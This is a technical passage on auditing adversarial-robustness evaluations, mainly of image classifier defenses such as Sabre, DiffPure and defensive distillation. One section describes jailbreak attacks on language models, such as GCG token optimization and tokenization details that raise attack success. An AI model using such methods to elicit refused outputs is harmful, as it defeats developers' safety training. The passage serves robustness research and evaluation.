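**Resizing and cropping.** Many ImageNet pipelines resize an image to 256 × 256 and crop it to the central 224 × 224. If the attack perturbs and saves the cropped image, and the scoring script then applies both transforms again, the network receives the perturbation enlarged by a seventh, smoothed by interpolation and trimmed at the edges. Adversarial perturbations tend to depend on fine pixel patterns, so many of them will stop working, and the defense will look more robust than it is. Clean accuracy changes little, because networks still classify most ordinary photographs correctly after a slight enlargement. Leaving on the random shifts and mirroring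 used in training causes a similar problem, because the attack then optimizes the perturbation for one crop and the script scores it on another.

OpenCV, a common image library, loads colour channels in the order blue, green, red, while most other tools use red, green, blue. If only one of the attack and scoring scripts converts between these orders, red and blue will be swapped between the two scripts. Passing a solid red image through both and printing the results will show whether their channel orders match.

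Code can mistakenly apply a transform twice or skip it. For example, normalization turns a mid-grey red value of 0.5 into 0.035, and normalizing again gives −1.85, close to the value for black. If this happens in the scoring script, somebody notices because clean accuracy collapses. But clean accuracy stays normal if the error is only in the attack, which then optimizes against a network that receives badly distorted images. Reproducing the clean accuracy therefore cannot rule out an error confined to the attack.

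Skipping a transform is most serious when the transform is the defense. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defense where possible, and they specifically mention including preprocessing.

One test covers all of these errors. At the end of the attack, the auditor records the labels that the attack's copy of the model gives to the final images, then compares them with the labels from the scoring script:

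```
(attack_model(adv).argmax(1) == score_model(adv).argmax(1)).all()
```

Each name here stands for the full path its script uses, including any saving and loading. For a deterministic defense, the labels should agree on every image, apart from rare near-ties. If the attack's copy gets 90% of the images wrong and the scoring script only 20%, the perturbations were lost somewhere between the attack and the scoring. Comparing logits on clean images is a stricter check, since two slightly different models can still agree on most labels.

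No confirmed case has turned up in which correcting only the resize, crop or channel order broke a published defense. Such cases may be hard to find because a critic who writes a new evaluation can remove the mismatch without noticing it. In the best-documented mismatch, the attack and the score used the same images but different networks.

### Batch normalization and the defense of Sarkar and colleagues

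A batch normalization layer rescales the values a inside a network:

$$\mathrm{BN}(a)=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+\eta}}+\beta$$

γ and β are learned parameters, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean μ and variance s² come from the current batch in training mode and from stored averages in inference mode, which `eval()` switches on.

Running an attack in training mode causes two problems. The output for one image depends on the other images in the batch, and any effect that the perturbations share tends to cancel out. For example, if they raise an internal value by 0.5 in every image, the batch mean also rises by 0.5, and the batch normalization layer subtracts the increase. The gradient therefore doesn't steer the attack toward such shifts, even though they would change the layer's output in evaluation mode, when it subtracts a stored average instead.

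The stored averages also change. By default, each forward pass in PyTorch's training mode replaces a tenth of each average. After 20 attack steps, the original average has a weight of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the rest comes from images under attack. Switching to inference mode for scoring doesn't restore the original averages, so the scored model differs from the trained one.

These effects usually favour the defender, since the model changes while the attack optimizes against it. But they can also damage the classifier and lower its accuracy. A typical symptom is that an image's predicted label changes with the batch size or the order of the images. `any(m.training for m in model.modules())` should return `False` both before and after the attack. Comparing the stored averages before and after the attack catches layers that were switched back to training mode between those two checks.

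In *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021) proposed a defense whose extra training computation they put at 10–20% of adversarial training's. Their network learns to match the saliency maps of a teacher network that has already had adversarial training. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a network's score for the correct class. In a second phase, the target narrows step by step to the teacher's most important 50% of pixels.

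On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they reported an accuracy of 90.63% on clean images, 67.84% under FGSM, 59.59% under 20-step PGD and 54.71% under AutoAttack. For ordinary adversarial training, they reported 45.90% under 20-step PGD and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

These figures pass the consistency checks that an auditor can run on a paper. Accuracy under attack is below clean accuracy, PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM does, and random restarts changed the results by only about 0.02 points. Adding steps had little effect, which normally suggests that the attack has converged. The evaluation also included AutoAttack, which would have reassured most reviewers.

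Zimmermann and colleagues reduced this defense's robust accuracy to at most 1% after their test with planted adversarial examples flagged its evaluation. They give the originally reported accuracy as 60.15%, slightly above the 59.59% in the main results of Sarkar and colleagues. The source of the difference is unclear, but it is small compared with the fall of almost 60 points.

Their repair froze the batch normalization statistics and also raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The original paper helps to separate the two effects, because Sarkar and colleagues had tried longer attacks themselves:

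| Batch normalization | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 70 or 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original evaluation | 59.59% | 58.22% |
| Frozen | not reported | at most 1% |

Assuming that the longer runs used the same code, extra steps alone lowered the defense's accuracy by less than 1.5 points, to 58.04% at 100 steps. More steps could not have broken the defense while the statistics were changing, so freezing them was essential. The missing run is 20 steps with frozen statistics. If accuracy in that run were 2%, the bug would explain almost all of the drop, but 30% would mean that the original attack was also too short.

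### Language models

The same check applies to defenses of language models, where the attacker writes text that leads the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Evaluators report the attack success rate, and a lower rate makes the model look more robust. These attacks have no pixel budget, but the attacker's text still passes through code before it reaches the model.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the numbered pieces of words that the model takes as input. A chat template surrounds the user's text with markers that show who is speaking, and may add a system message with the developer's instructions. An attack can optimize the token numbers directly. The best-known example, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends tokens to a request and repeatedly swaps them for others that make a compliant answer more likely.

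*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) defines an admissible input as a token sequence that a user's text could produce. The network accepts other sequences too, but a real attacker cannot send them, just as they cannot send a pixel value of 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an attack finds the tokens for "sun" and "flower" side by side. Written out as text, they form "sunflower", which the tokenizer may turn into a single token, so the model would receive an input that the attack never tested.

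Existing tools check for this by converting the attacker's added tokens to text and back. This misses cases where the last token of the request merges with the first token of the addition. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes an evaluation toolbox that tokenizes the whole conversation at once instead. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, its filter rejected 56.4% of candidates, compared with 54.7% for nanoGCG, a widely used implementation. The average difference is small, but it appeared in 94% of the runs. In some cases, 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were impossible to send, and failing to reject them favours the attacker.

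A missing space in the attack's target answer can make a model look more robust than it is. Llama 2, a model from Meta, begins every answer with a whitespace token that its tokenizer does not add automatically. If the target leaves this token out, the attack pushes the model toward a sequence it would almost never produce. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 requests, the success rate after 250 steps was 91% with the token and 63% without it. Much of this whitespace disappears when software converts tokens back to text, so the printed answer can look right in both cases. To catch the error, the auditor has to compare the target's token IDs with those of an answer the model generated.

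*AdversariaLLM* also reports a gain of up to 28 percentage points, again with GCG on Llama 2, from correcting whitespace and other tokenization details. This is probably mostly the same effect. Tim Beyer is the corresponding author of both papers, so they don't confirm it independently.

The version of Beyer and colleagues' paper in the proceedings of ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, also measures the effect of other settings on GCG's success against Llama 3.1 8B:

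| Setting changed from the reference | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (Meta's template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights) | 77% |
| Default template of the Hugging Face library | 85% |
| nanoGCG's token filter | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The paper's text reports that 8-bit weights lowered success by 14 points, but that comparison also changes the template. With the template held fixed, the drop is 6 points. With only 100 requests per setting, a gap of 6 or 8 points is at most about one and a half standard errors if we treat the runs as separate samples. Using the same requests in every run makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but only the effect of the system message is clearly larger than the noise.

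Each evaluation in these rows used the same settings from start to finish. The rows show that the settings are part of the model under test, but they don't measure what happens when an attack is optimized under one setting and scored under another, as when a researcher runs GCG on 16-bit weights and then scores the prompts on an 8-bit copy. The whitespace result comes closer to measuring such a mismatch, because in that case the attack's target differed from what the model produces.

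An evaluator can check that the inputs match by saving the full list of token IDs at the last attack step and comparing it with the list the scoring code sends to the model. *AdversariaLLM* stores these lists by default, partly because some chat templates insert the current date, which changes the input if the evaluation is repeated a day later. Beyer and colleagues recommend that attacks also save their result as text a user could type. If tokenizing that text inside the full template doesn't reproduce the saved list, the attack and the score used different inputs.

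Even when the attack and the score use the same input, batching can change the model's answer. To save time, evaluators often generate answers to many prompts together, padding the shorter prompts to equal length. *AdversariaLLM* compared these batched answers with answers generated one at a time, always choosing the most probable token to remove randomness. With the standard Hugging Face function, Llama 3.1 8B produced the same 256 tokens in only 19% of cases. The generation function in the paper's own toolbox raised this to 71%. The worst result came from R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, whose batched and single answers matched for less than half a token on average with the standard function and about 110 tokens with the toolbox's. On Phi-3-mini, however, the toolbox's function did slightly worse than the standard one.

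*AdversariaLLM* reports that the differences are too large to be ordinary rounding error, but the comparison does not show how many answers changed from refusal to compliance. An auditor can measure this for a particular defense by scoring the same sample of prompts one at a time and in a batch.

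## Checking the gradients that the attack receives

An evaluation can pass the right image to the right model and still report a false robust accuracy because the gradient is wrong. PGD under the max-norm uses only the gradient's signs, so a gradient that is a thousand times too small doesn't affect the attack. But wrong signs move the pixels the wrong way, and a zero gradient doesn't move them at all. In most of these cases the program still finishes and prints a high robust accuracy.

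### How code cuts, zeroes or reverses a gradient

**Detached tensors.** PyTorch records the operations of the forward pass and works backward through the record to compute the gradient. Some code returns correct values but leaves no record, such as a call to `x.detach()`, a conversion of an image to a NumPy array and back, or anything run under `torch.no_grad()`. Programmers often do this on purpose, to save memory or to call a library that PyTorch cannot differentiate.

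PyTorch usually stops with an error if the code cuts the only path from the image to the loss, but not if it cuts one of several paths. Suppose a defense estimates the noise n(x) in an image and subtracts it, giving u = x − n(x). The slope of u is 1 − n′(x), but if the code detaches n(x), PyTorch computes a slope of 1. At a pixel where n′(x) is 1.2, the true slope is −0.2, so the attack moves that pixel in the wrong direction.

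**Rounding.** Like rounding, thresholding and picking the largest value give PGD a gradient of zero.

**Custom gradients.** A programmer can also write the backward pass by hand, and PyTorch doesn't check it against the forward pass. One wrong minus sign makes an attack lower the loss instead of raising it. Finite precision can also corrupt a gradient. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) examines this error.

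A BPDA wrapper around an operation that doesn't need one can stop an attack completely. Suppose a filter replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average m, and the loss is 3u₁ − u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the filtered pixels. Both equal m, so the loss is 2m, and the attacker should raise both pixels. Raising each by 0.03 raises the loss by 0.06.

A wrapper that treats the filter as the identity gives the gradient (3, −1). PGD then raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount, so neither their average nor the loss changes, no matter how many steps PGD takes.

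### Testing a gradient

The easiest test is to print the gradient norm for each image, since a few large values can hide many zeros in a batch average. A norm of exactly zero means that the attack has no direction to follow. A large norm is only weak evidence that the gradient is useful. In the filter example, the useless gradient has a norm of about 3.2, more than twice that of the correct one.

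A finite-difference test compares the gradient with the change in loss that it predicts. For a direction v and a small distance h,

$$\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h}\approx \nabla_x L\cdot v$$

A natural choice for v is the sign of the gradient, because PGD steps in that direction. The right-hand side is then the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A random direction is a weaker test because the slope along it is usually small with 3,072 colour values, and so hard to distinguish from numerical noise.

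```
g = gradient of loss(defended(x), y) with respect to x
v = sign(g)
predicted = (g * v).sum()
for h in [0.001, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1]:
    up   = loss(defended(x + h * v), y)
    down = loss(defended(x - h * v), y)
    print(h, predicted, (up - down) / (2 * h))
```

With the unnecessary wrapper around the filter, the predicted slope is 4 but the measured slope is 0. Removing the wrapper makes both slopes 2. If the defense is randomized, both loss calls need the same random seed, or the noise will hide the difference between the two losses. Running the test on one stage of the defense at a time shows which stage causes the mismatch.

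A mismatch at small h can occur without a bug. When BPDA replaces the gradient of a rounding step, the measured slope at h = 0.001 is usually zero, and the substitute gradient is meant to differ from it. Larger values of h matter more because the attacker can change each pixel by up to the full budget ε.

For the same reason, the auditor should look at the loss across the full budget, from x − εv to x + εv. On most images, the loss should be higher at x + εv than at either x − εv or x plus ε times a random pattern of signs. If the loss at both ends is similar to the loss at the random point, the gradient carries no information. If the loss is usually higher at x − εv, the gradient probably points backward, and running the whole attack with a negative step size will confirm it.

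### Sabre's four code releases

Sabre's authors released four versions of its code in 2024, and each had a gradient fault. Its impossible figures had already suggested that the attack was failing. Carlini broke each version with a small edit:

| Release | Fault | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needless BPDA wrapper around the whole preprocessor | Remove the wrapper | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST with 100 steps instead of 7 |
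| 2 | Rounding function with a negative slope | Wrap the rounding in BPDA | CIFAR-10 fully broken, 21% attack success on MNIST |
| 3 | Rounding to eight levels, with zero gradient | Skip the rounding line during the attack | Accuracy falls from an apparent 90% to 0% |
| 4 | Gradient that points away from adversarial examples | Negate the step size | 4% accuracy |

The code in Release 1 wrapped Sabre's entire transformation in BPDA. Sabre filters an image's frequencies, so the attack probably used its perturbation budget on patterns that the filter then removed, as in the two-pixel example. On CIFAR-10, removing the wrapper was enough for the attack to succeed. On MNIST, the successful attack also used 100 steps instead of 7, so the robust accuracy of zero there reflects both changes.

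**Release 2.** The authors added a step that rounds pixel values before classification. The lines that Carlini printed in his blog post choose the number of decimals d from a setting called `eps`, presumably the attacker's budget:

$$d=\max\big(\min(-\lfloor\log_{10}(1.25\,\mathrm{eps})\rfloor-1,\;1),\;0\big)$$

For a budget of 8/255, common on CIFAR-10, this gives one decimal, so pixels round to the nearest tenth. For the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, it gives no decimals, so every pixel becomes 0 or 1. The switch from one decimal to none happens at 0.08. If `eps` is the attacker's budget, a plot of accuracy against budget shows different defenses on either side of 0.08.

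The authors tried to write this rounding so that PyTorch could differentiate it. With s = 10^d and a small positive constant e, their function amounts to

$$r(x)=\frac{\lfloor sx\rfloor}{s}-ex+\frac{H(x)}{s}$$

where H(x) is 1 if the value should round up and 0 otherwise. The first and last terms are flat except where they jump. Only −ex has a slope, so almost everywhere

$$r'(x)=-e \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_x L=-e\,\nabla_r L$$

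PGD discards the size of e but keeps the minus sign, so it takes full steps in exactly the opposite direction from the one that increases the classifier's loss.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.54, r rounds to one decimal, the loss is 2r(x), and e has an illustrative value of 0.01. Raising the pixel slightly would change its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6 and increase the loss by about 0.2. But the computed gradient is −0.02, so PGD lowers the pixel. With a budget of 8/255, the pixel ends at 0.509, which still rounds to 0.5.

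A finite-difference test with a small h does not catch this fault. The slope really is −e, and PyTorch computed it correctly. The function is the problem, because it falls very slightly between jumps and rises at each one. Along the direction that PGD chooses, which here means lowering the pixel, the test gives:

| h | Slope predicted by the gradient | Slope measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
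| 0.03 | 0.02 | −3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | −2.0 |

Wrapping the rounding function in BPDA replaces the slope of −e with 1, which corrects the signs of the gradient. This broke the defense completely on CIFAR-10.

MNIST was harder to attack. If every pixel rounds to 0 or 1 and the attacker can move it by at most 0.3, only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can change their rounded value. Most of an MNIST image is plain black or white, so the attacker controls little more than the edges of the strokes. Carlini's attack succeeded on 21% of images, compared with a reported 13% for binarization alone. Unless the two attacks differed in strength, Sabre's filter made a binarized model slightly less robust.

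**Release 3.** In late May the authors sent new code, which by Carlini's account changed about 300 lines. It used ordinary rounding to reduce pixels to eight levels, which made the gradient zero. The unmodified evaluation gave an apparent accuracy of 90%. When Carlini commented out the rounding line during the attack, accuracy fell to 0%.

This rounding gave so little protection because it removes the gradient but leaves the attacker with about as much influence over the image as before. If the eight levels run from 0 to 1, they are 0.143 apart. If pixel values are also evenly spread and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker can push about 22% of the pixels up to the next level. The average change across all pixels is then 0.22 × 0.143, or about 0.031, the same as without rounding. Binarization helps on MNIST only because so few MNIST pixels lie near the threshold.

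A fourth version of the defense existed by 1 July 2024, when Carlini last revised his paper. He reduced its accuracy to 4% by negating the step size, so that PGD moved against the gradient. With a correct gradient, this would have lowered the loss and made the classifier more accurate. The drop in accuracy is therefore strong evidence that the gradient pointed backward. Running the attack once in each direction would have revealed this.

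None of these edits made the defense easier to fool at scoring time. Adding or removing a BPDA wrapper does not change the model's predictions, and only the attack uses the step size. Skipping the rounding line in release 3 does change the model, so Carlini restored that line before the final scoring.

### The dispute over the missing components

After Carlini reported the first bug, Sabre's authors said that the initial code release had been incomplete, and they published the version with rounding. They said they had left the rounding out of their paper because it was not fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini answered that this explanation contradicts itself. The defense should still work without an unimportant step, but it had just fallen to 0% without the rounding. If the rounding is necessary, the paper should have described it.

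The MNIST results support Carlini. Attack success is 13% with binarization alone and 21% with binarization and Sabre together, while Sabre without binarization has no robustness. Binarization, the omitted component, therefore provides all the protection on that dataset. The authors may well have used it in their original experiments and lost it while preparing the code for release. The omission would then be an honest mistake, but the paper would still be crediting the frequency filter with robustness that came from rounding.

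When Carlini sent them the second break, they replied that the rounding needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. He wrote to them six times over six weeks asking for code or a description, then asked the symposium's program chairs for help. He still received no details, so he published on 6 May, two weeks before the conference. The third release came out three weeks later.

Neither the authors nor the symposium appears to have published a correction.

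### Diffusion-based purification

Correcting the gradient faults in Sabre took one line of code. Diffusion-based purification, a family of preprocessor defenses, has had similar trouble for years because its gradients take a lot of computation. These defenses use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. They add random noise to the input to mask any adversarial perturbation, then remove the noise over many small steps and pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

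The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. On CIFAR-10 it takes 100 denoising steps, and each step runs a large network. To differentiate through all of them in the usual way, PyTorch would have to keep the intermediate values of 100 network runs in memory. Attackers have used four ways around this:

- BPDA treats the purifier as the identity function in the backward pass.
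- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation backward in time, without storing the intermediate values.
- A surrogate process purifies the image in fewer steps, perhaps 10 instead of 100, so that ordinary differentiation fits in memory.
- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step. In the backward pass, it reruns one step at a time to recover the values that the gradient needs.

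Checkpointing should give the exact gradient, at the cost of extra computation. The others approximate it.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared several ways to compute the gradient on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The attack was PGD with 200 steps, and each step averaged the gradient over 20 random runs of the purifier (expectation over transformation, or EOT). DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy under the adjoint method but only 46.84% under the surrogate. GDMP, another purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

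Their results for two defenses without diffusion models also depended on which gradient the attack used. DISCO's robust accuracy was 47.18% when the attack used BPDA and 0% when it used the defense's own gradient. SODEF adds a differential equation to a classifier that has 53.69% robust accuracy by itself. Adding SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method, but lowered it to 49.28% when the attack used the full gradient.

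These were weak attacks rather than coding errors, because the adjoint method was a deliberate choice, and an understandable one given the memory problem. The adjoint gradient is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim point out that in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

### Faults in the checkpointing code

Researchers then turned to checkpointing. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports faults in every earlier implementation it examined. Three of the faults could change a gradient substantially.

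**Mismatched times.** The denoising network takes as input a time that represents how much noise remains. The popular solver library torchsde stores this time as a PyTorch tensor, while the checkpointing code may keep an ordinary Python number. The two round differently, and the differences build up over 100 steps, so the backward pass reruns the network at slightly different times from the forward pass. On one CIFAR-10 image with DiffPure's standard settings, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself.

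**Missing guidance gradients.** GDMP steers each denoising step toward the original input, so the input affects the result through both the noisy image and this guidance. The earlier code computed gradients only through the noisy image, which has the same effect as detaching a tensor. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which differentiation libraries leave out by default.

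In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed an attack that targets the inputs and random paths on which purification is most vulnerable. According to Kassis and colleagues, the released code ran the forward pass in fine steps but computed gradients for coarse steps at the stored fine-step images, so the result was not the gradient of either process. They measured a relative error of about 1 in the gradient at the settings that Wang and colleagues used.

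These error sizes are hard to interpret. Kassis and colleagues say that a relative error of 100% shows the faulty gradient is nearly at right angles to the correct one, but two gradients of equal length at right angles would give an error of about 141%. An error of 100% could also come from a faulty gradient that is almost zero, or from one of the right length that is 60 degrees off. For missing guidance they report a relative error above 10,000, which implies that the faulty gradient is about ten thousand times too long. PGD under the max-norm ignores the gradient's length, so none of these numbers measures how much the faulty gradients weakened the attack. The share of pixels on which the two gradients have the same sign would be more informative, with 50% being no better than guessing.

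### How much the corrections changed

Robust accuracy is the better evidence. The table gives results for the same type of CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 8/255, with each final image purified once. The first checkpointing row comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), by Liu and colleagues, who used checkpointing to compute what they describe as the exact gradient.

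| Gradient of the purifier | Measured by | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Lee and Kim | 81.45% | 75.59% |
| Adjoint method | Lee and Kim | 74.38% | not reported |
| Surrogate | Lee and Kim | 46.84% | 24.06% |
| Checkpointing, earlier code | Liu and colleagues | 62.11% | not reported |
| Checkpointing, corrected code | Kassis and colleagues | 48.05% | 19.53% |

Part of the 14-point gap between the two checkpointing results for DiffPure may come from more averaging rather than from corrected code. Kassis and colleagues averaged each gradient over 128 random runs of the purifier, and they say that earlier work typically used 10 to 20. More runs give a less noisy gradient, which makes the attack stronger.

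A second comparison removes most of that doubt. Liu and colleagues also scored each final image with 20 purifications and counted the attack as successful if any of them produced a wrong label. Kassis and colleagues repeated this with only 10 runs per gradient, and DiffPure fell from 56.25% to 30.86% and GDMP from 40.97% to 10.55%. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images, so the standard error of their figures is at most about 3 points. Gaps of 25 and 30 points are far too large to be due to chance, and extra averaging can't explain them. The corrected gradient is the most likely cause, although other details of the two attacks may differ.

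However, the corrected code did not lower the best available figure for DiffPure, because the surrogate had already reached 46.84% in 2023. Kassis and colleagues list the surrogate results as 48.28% on DiffPure and 24.53% on GDMP, which would put their attack slightly ahead on DiffPure. Those numbers equal Lee and Kim's averages plus one standard deviation (46.84 + 1.44 and 24.06 + 0.47). Compared with the averages, the corrected attack is about a point behind on DiffPure and 4.5 points ahead on GDMP, where following the guidance should matter most.

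Kassis and colleagues also used a different attack, AutoAttack with 10 steps, which Lee and Kim had found much weaker than PGD on DiffPure. With the surrogate gradient, AutoAttack left 63.60% accuracy and PGD left 46.84%. Corrected gradients and more averaging seem to have made up most of that difference.

Kassis and colleagues also compared the surrogate and exact gradients, with the defense taking a majority vote over 10 purifications. Accuracy was 43.75% with the surrogate and 39.45% with the exact gradient. The gap is 11 images out of 256, which makes an advantage for exact gradients plausible but is far from proving it "unequivocally", as they say it does.

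*ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purifier, criticizes both the adjoint and the surrogate evaluations of DiffPure. It reports that DiffPure has 42.16% robust accuracy and 92.38% clean accuracy when the purifier adds 100 steps of noise. At 150 steps, robust accuracy rises to 49.02% and clean accuracy falls to 87.89%. The later evaluations put DiffPure's robust accuracy between 40% and 50% for a single purification, well below the 70% or more that the adjoint method had suggested but well above zero.

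### MimicDiffusion

Missing guidance gradients had their largest effect on MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. If the gradient computation ignores the guidance, nothing connects the loss to the input, and the attack receives no useful gradient. The original paper reported robust accuracies of 92.67% and 92.26% on two classifiers. With guidance gradients included, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% and 27.73% by majority vote over 128 purifications. When they counted an image as broken if any of its 128 purified versions was misclassified, accuracy was 2.73% and 4.3%.

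The last two figures reflect both a better gradient and a much harsher scoring rule, so they overstate the effect of the correction. But the change in scoring can't explain the majority-vote results. If a single purification still gave the right label 92.67% of the time after the attack, at most about 15% of the images could be wrong on most of their purifications, so a majority vote would be right on at least about 85%. The measured 25.78% therefore required a much more effective attack, and supplying the missing gradient is the obvious explanation.

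### New attacks on purification

Some of the other low figures for purification come from new attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) computes gradients segment by segment to save memory and adds a loss that pushes the purifier's intermediate images off course. Kassis and colleagues cite a result of 46.88% for DiffAttack on DiffPure, close to the 48.05% they got with a standard loss, so the new loss seems to add little when the gradient works.

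Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even under majority vote. The attack limits a measure of perceived similarity instead of the max-norm, so it can change a pixel by more than 8/255. The result may matter a great deal in practice, but it doesn't refute a claim about a max-norm budget or show whether the earlier gradient code was wrong.

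### Testing gradients that don't fit in memory

Kassis and colleagues checked their own code by requiring every image recomputed in the backward pass to exactly match the one stored in the forward pass. This check detects mismatched times and noise that the code failed to reproduce. It even detected differences caused by the graphics card's choice of convolution routine, which changed the gradient by less than 0.01%.

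An exact match can't reveal a missing guidance gradient, because detaching a tensor doesn't change its value. Kassis and colleagues rely on a mathematical derivation for that part of the gradient. Another option is to shorten the purifier to a few steps, so that ordinary differentiation fits in memory, and compare the two gradients. This would expose a missing path, but it could miss the mismatched times, because their effect is negligible over a few steps and grows with the number of steps.

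The finite-difference test works on the full-length purifier. Apart from the gradient under test, it needs only forward passes, so memory is not a problem. Kassis and colleagues report that, for CIFAR-10, one purification takes about 5 seconds on an A100 graphics card and one gradient about 17. Checking an image at one value of h requires one gradient and two forward passes, which must use the same noise, so it would take less than half a minute.

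## Checking numerical precision

A program can use the correct formula for a gradient and still return zeros, because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. This usually happens in the classifier's last step, which turns logits into probabilities. Rounding can also invalidate a certificate, since its proof usually assumes exact real numbers.

### How a confident network loses its gradient

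A classifier with logits z₁, z₂ and so on converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, which equals log Σ e^{z_j} − z_y. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y]$$

In words, it is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. The gradient for the image weights the slope of each logit by these entries:

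$$\nabla_x L=\sum_i\big(p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y]\big)\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the logit of the correct one, class 1, is larger by Δ. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits has entries −p₂ and p₂, and p₂ is roughly e^{−Δ}, so a confident network has a tiny gradient. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't hurt PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. The program computes p₁ as 1/(1 + e^{−Δ}), and the denominator rounds to 1 once e^{−Δ} falls below 2⁻²⁴, which happens at a gap of about 17. The correct class's entry, p₁ − 1, is then exactly 0. The other entry is still about 4 × 10⁻⁸ at that gap, because floating-point numbers are much closer together near 0 than near 1.

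The computed gradient is now missing the correct logit's term. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the correct logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong logit at a rate of 1. The true gradient, p₂(1 − 3), is negative, so PGD should darken the pixel to narrow the gap between the logits. But the computed gradient, p₂ × 1, is positive, so PGD brightens the pixel and widens the gap.

The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or about e^{−103.3}. When the gap Δ reaches 104, e^{−Δ} rounds to 0, the whole gradient is zero, and PGD stops moving. Some hardware replaces the smallest numbers with zero, which lowers the gap at which this happens to about 87.

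| Number format | Gap at which the top probability becomes exactly 1 | Gap at which the other becomes exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range | 5.5 | 92.9 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 104.0 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 745.1 |

These limits apply to two classes and a softmax computed entirely in the given format. Many libraries compute the softmax in 32 bits even when the rest of the network uses 16, so the first limit may be reached later. Saturation affects the images that the attack has yet to break, because it occurs only on images that the model still classifies correctly.

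### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense that saturates the softmax by design. It divides the logits by a temperature T:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In defensive distillation, a first network learns the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100. Its output probabilities then serve as labels for a second network with the same architecture, which trains at the same temperature but classifies new images at temperature 1. Papernot and colleagues reported that this method cut attack success on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the gain to a reduction in gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

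The gradients are small because the temperature changes between training and testing. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network has to learn logits about 100 times larger to give confident answers. At test time, the softmax no longer divides them. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

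Suppose an image has a logit gap of 2 at the training temperature of 100. The two probabilities are 88% and 12%, which gives a usable gradient. At temperature 1 the gap is 200, and the second probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. A 32-bit floating-point number can't hold a value that small, so it becomes 0.

Dividing the logits by 100 restores the gradient. It also leaves every predicted label unchanged, because division by a positive number preserves the order of the logits. Lowering the temperature at test time therefore adds no robustness, and any robustness gain would have to come from training.

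Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with a modified version of the attack from Papernot's group, which turns a few pixels fully on or off to reach a chosen wrong label. The published attack used the gradients of the logits, which do not underflow. It failed on distilled networks because it gives equal weight to every change in a logit, even a change from −100 to −90 that leaves the probability at practically zero, and larger logits make this problem worse. Papernot's group told Carlini and Wagner that it had actually attacked distilled networks using the gradients of the probabilities, which do vanish.

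The modified attack divided the logits by T, used the gradients of the resulting probabilities, and chose pixels by a simpler rule. It made the network output the attacker's chosen label on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average, whereas the original attack succeeded on 0.45%. On a network without distillation, the modified attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner note that this comparison isn't quite fair, because they tuned the attack for distilled networks.

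Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reports 100% success against distillation on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with attacks that compare logits directly. It concludes that distillation adds almost no value, which fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10. With distillation, the average Euclidean distance to an adversarial example almost doubled on CIFAR-10, from 0.33 to 0.60, but rose only from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST.

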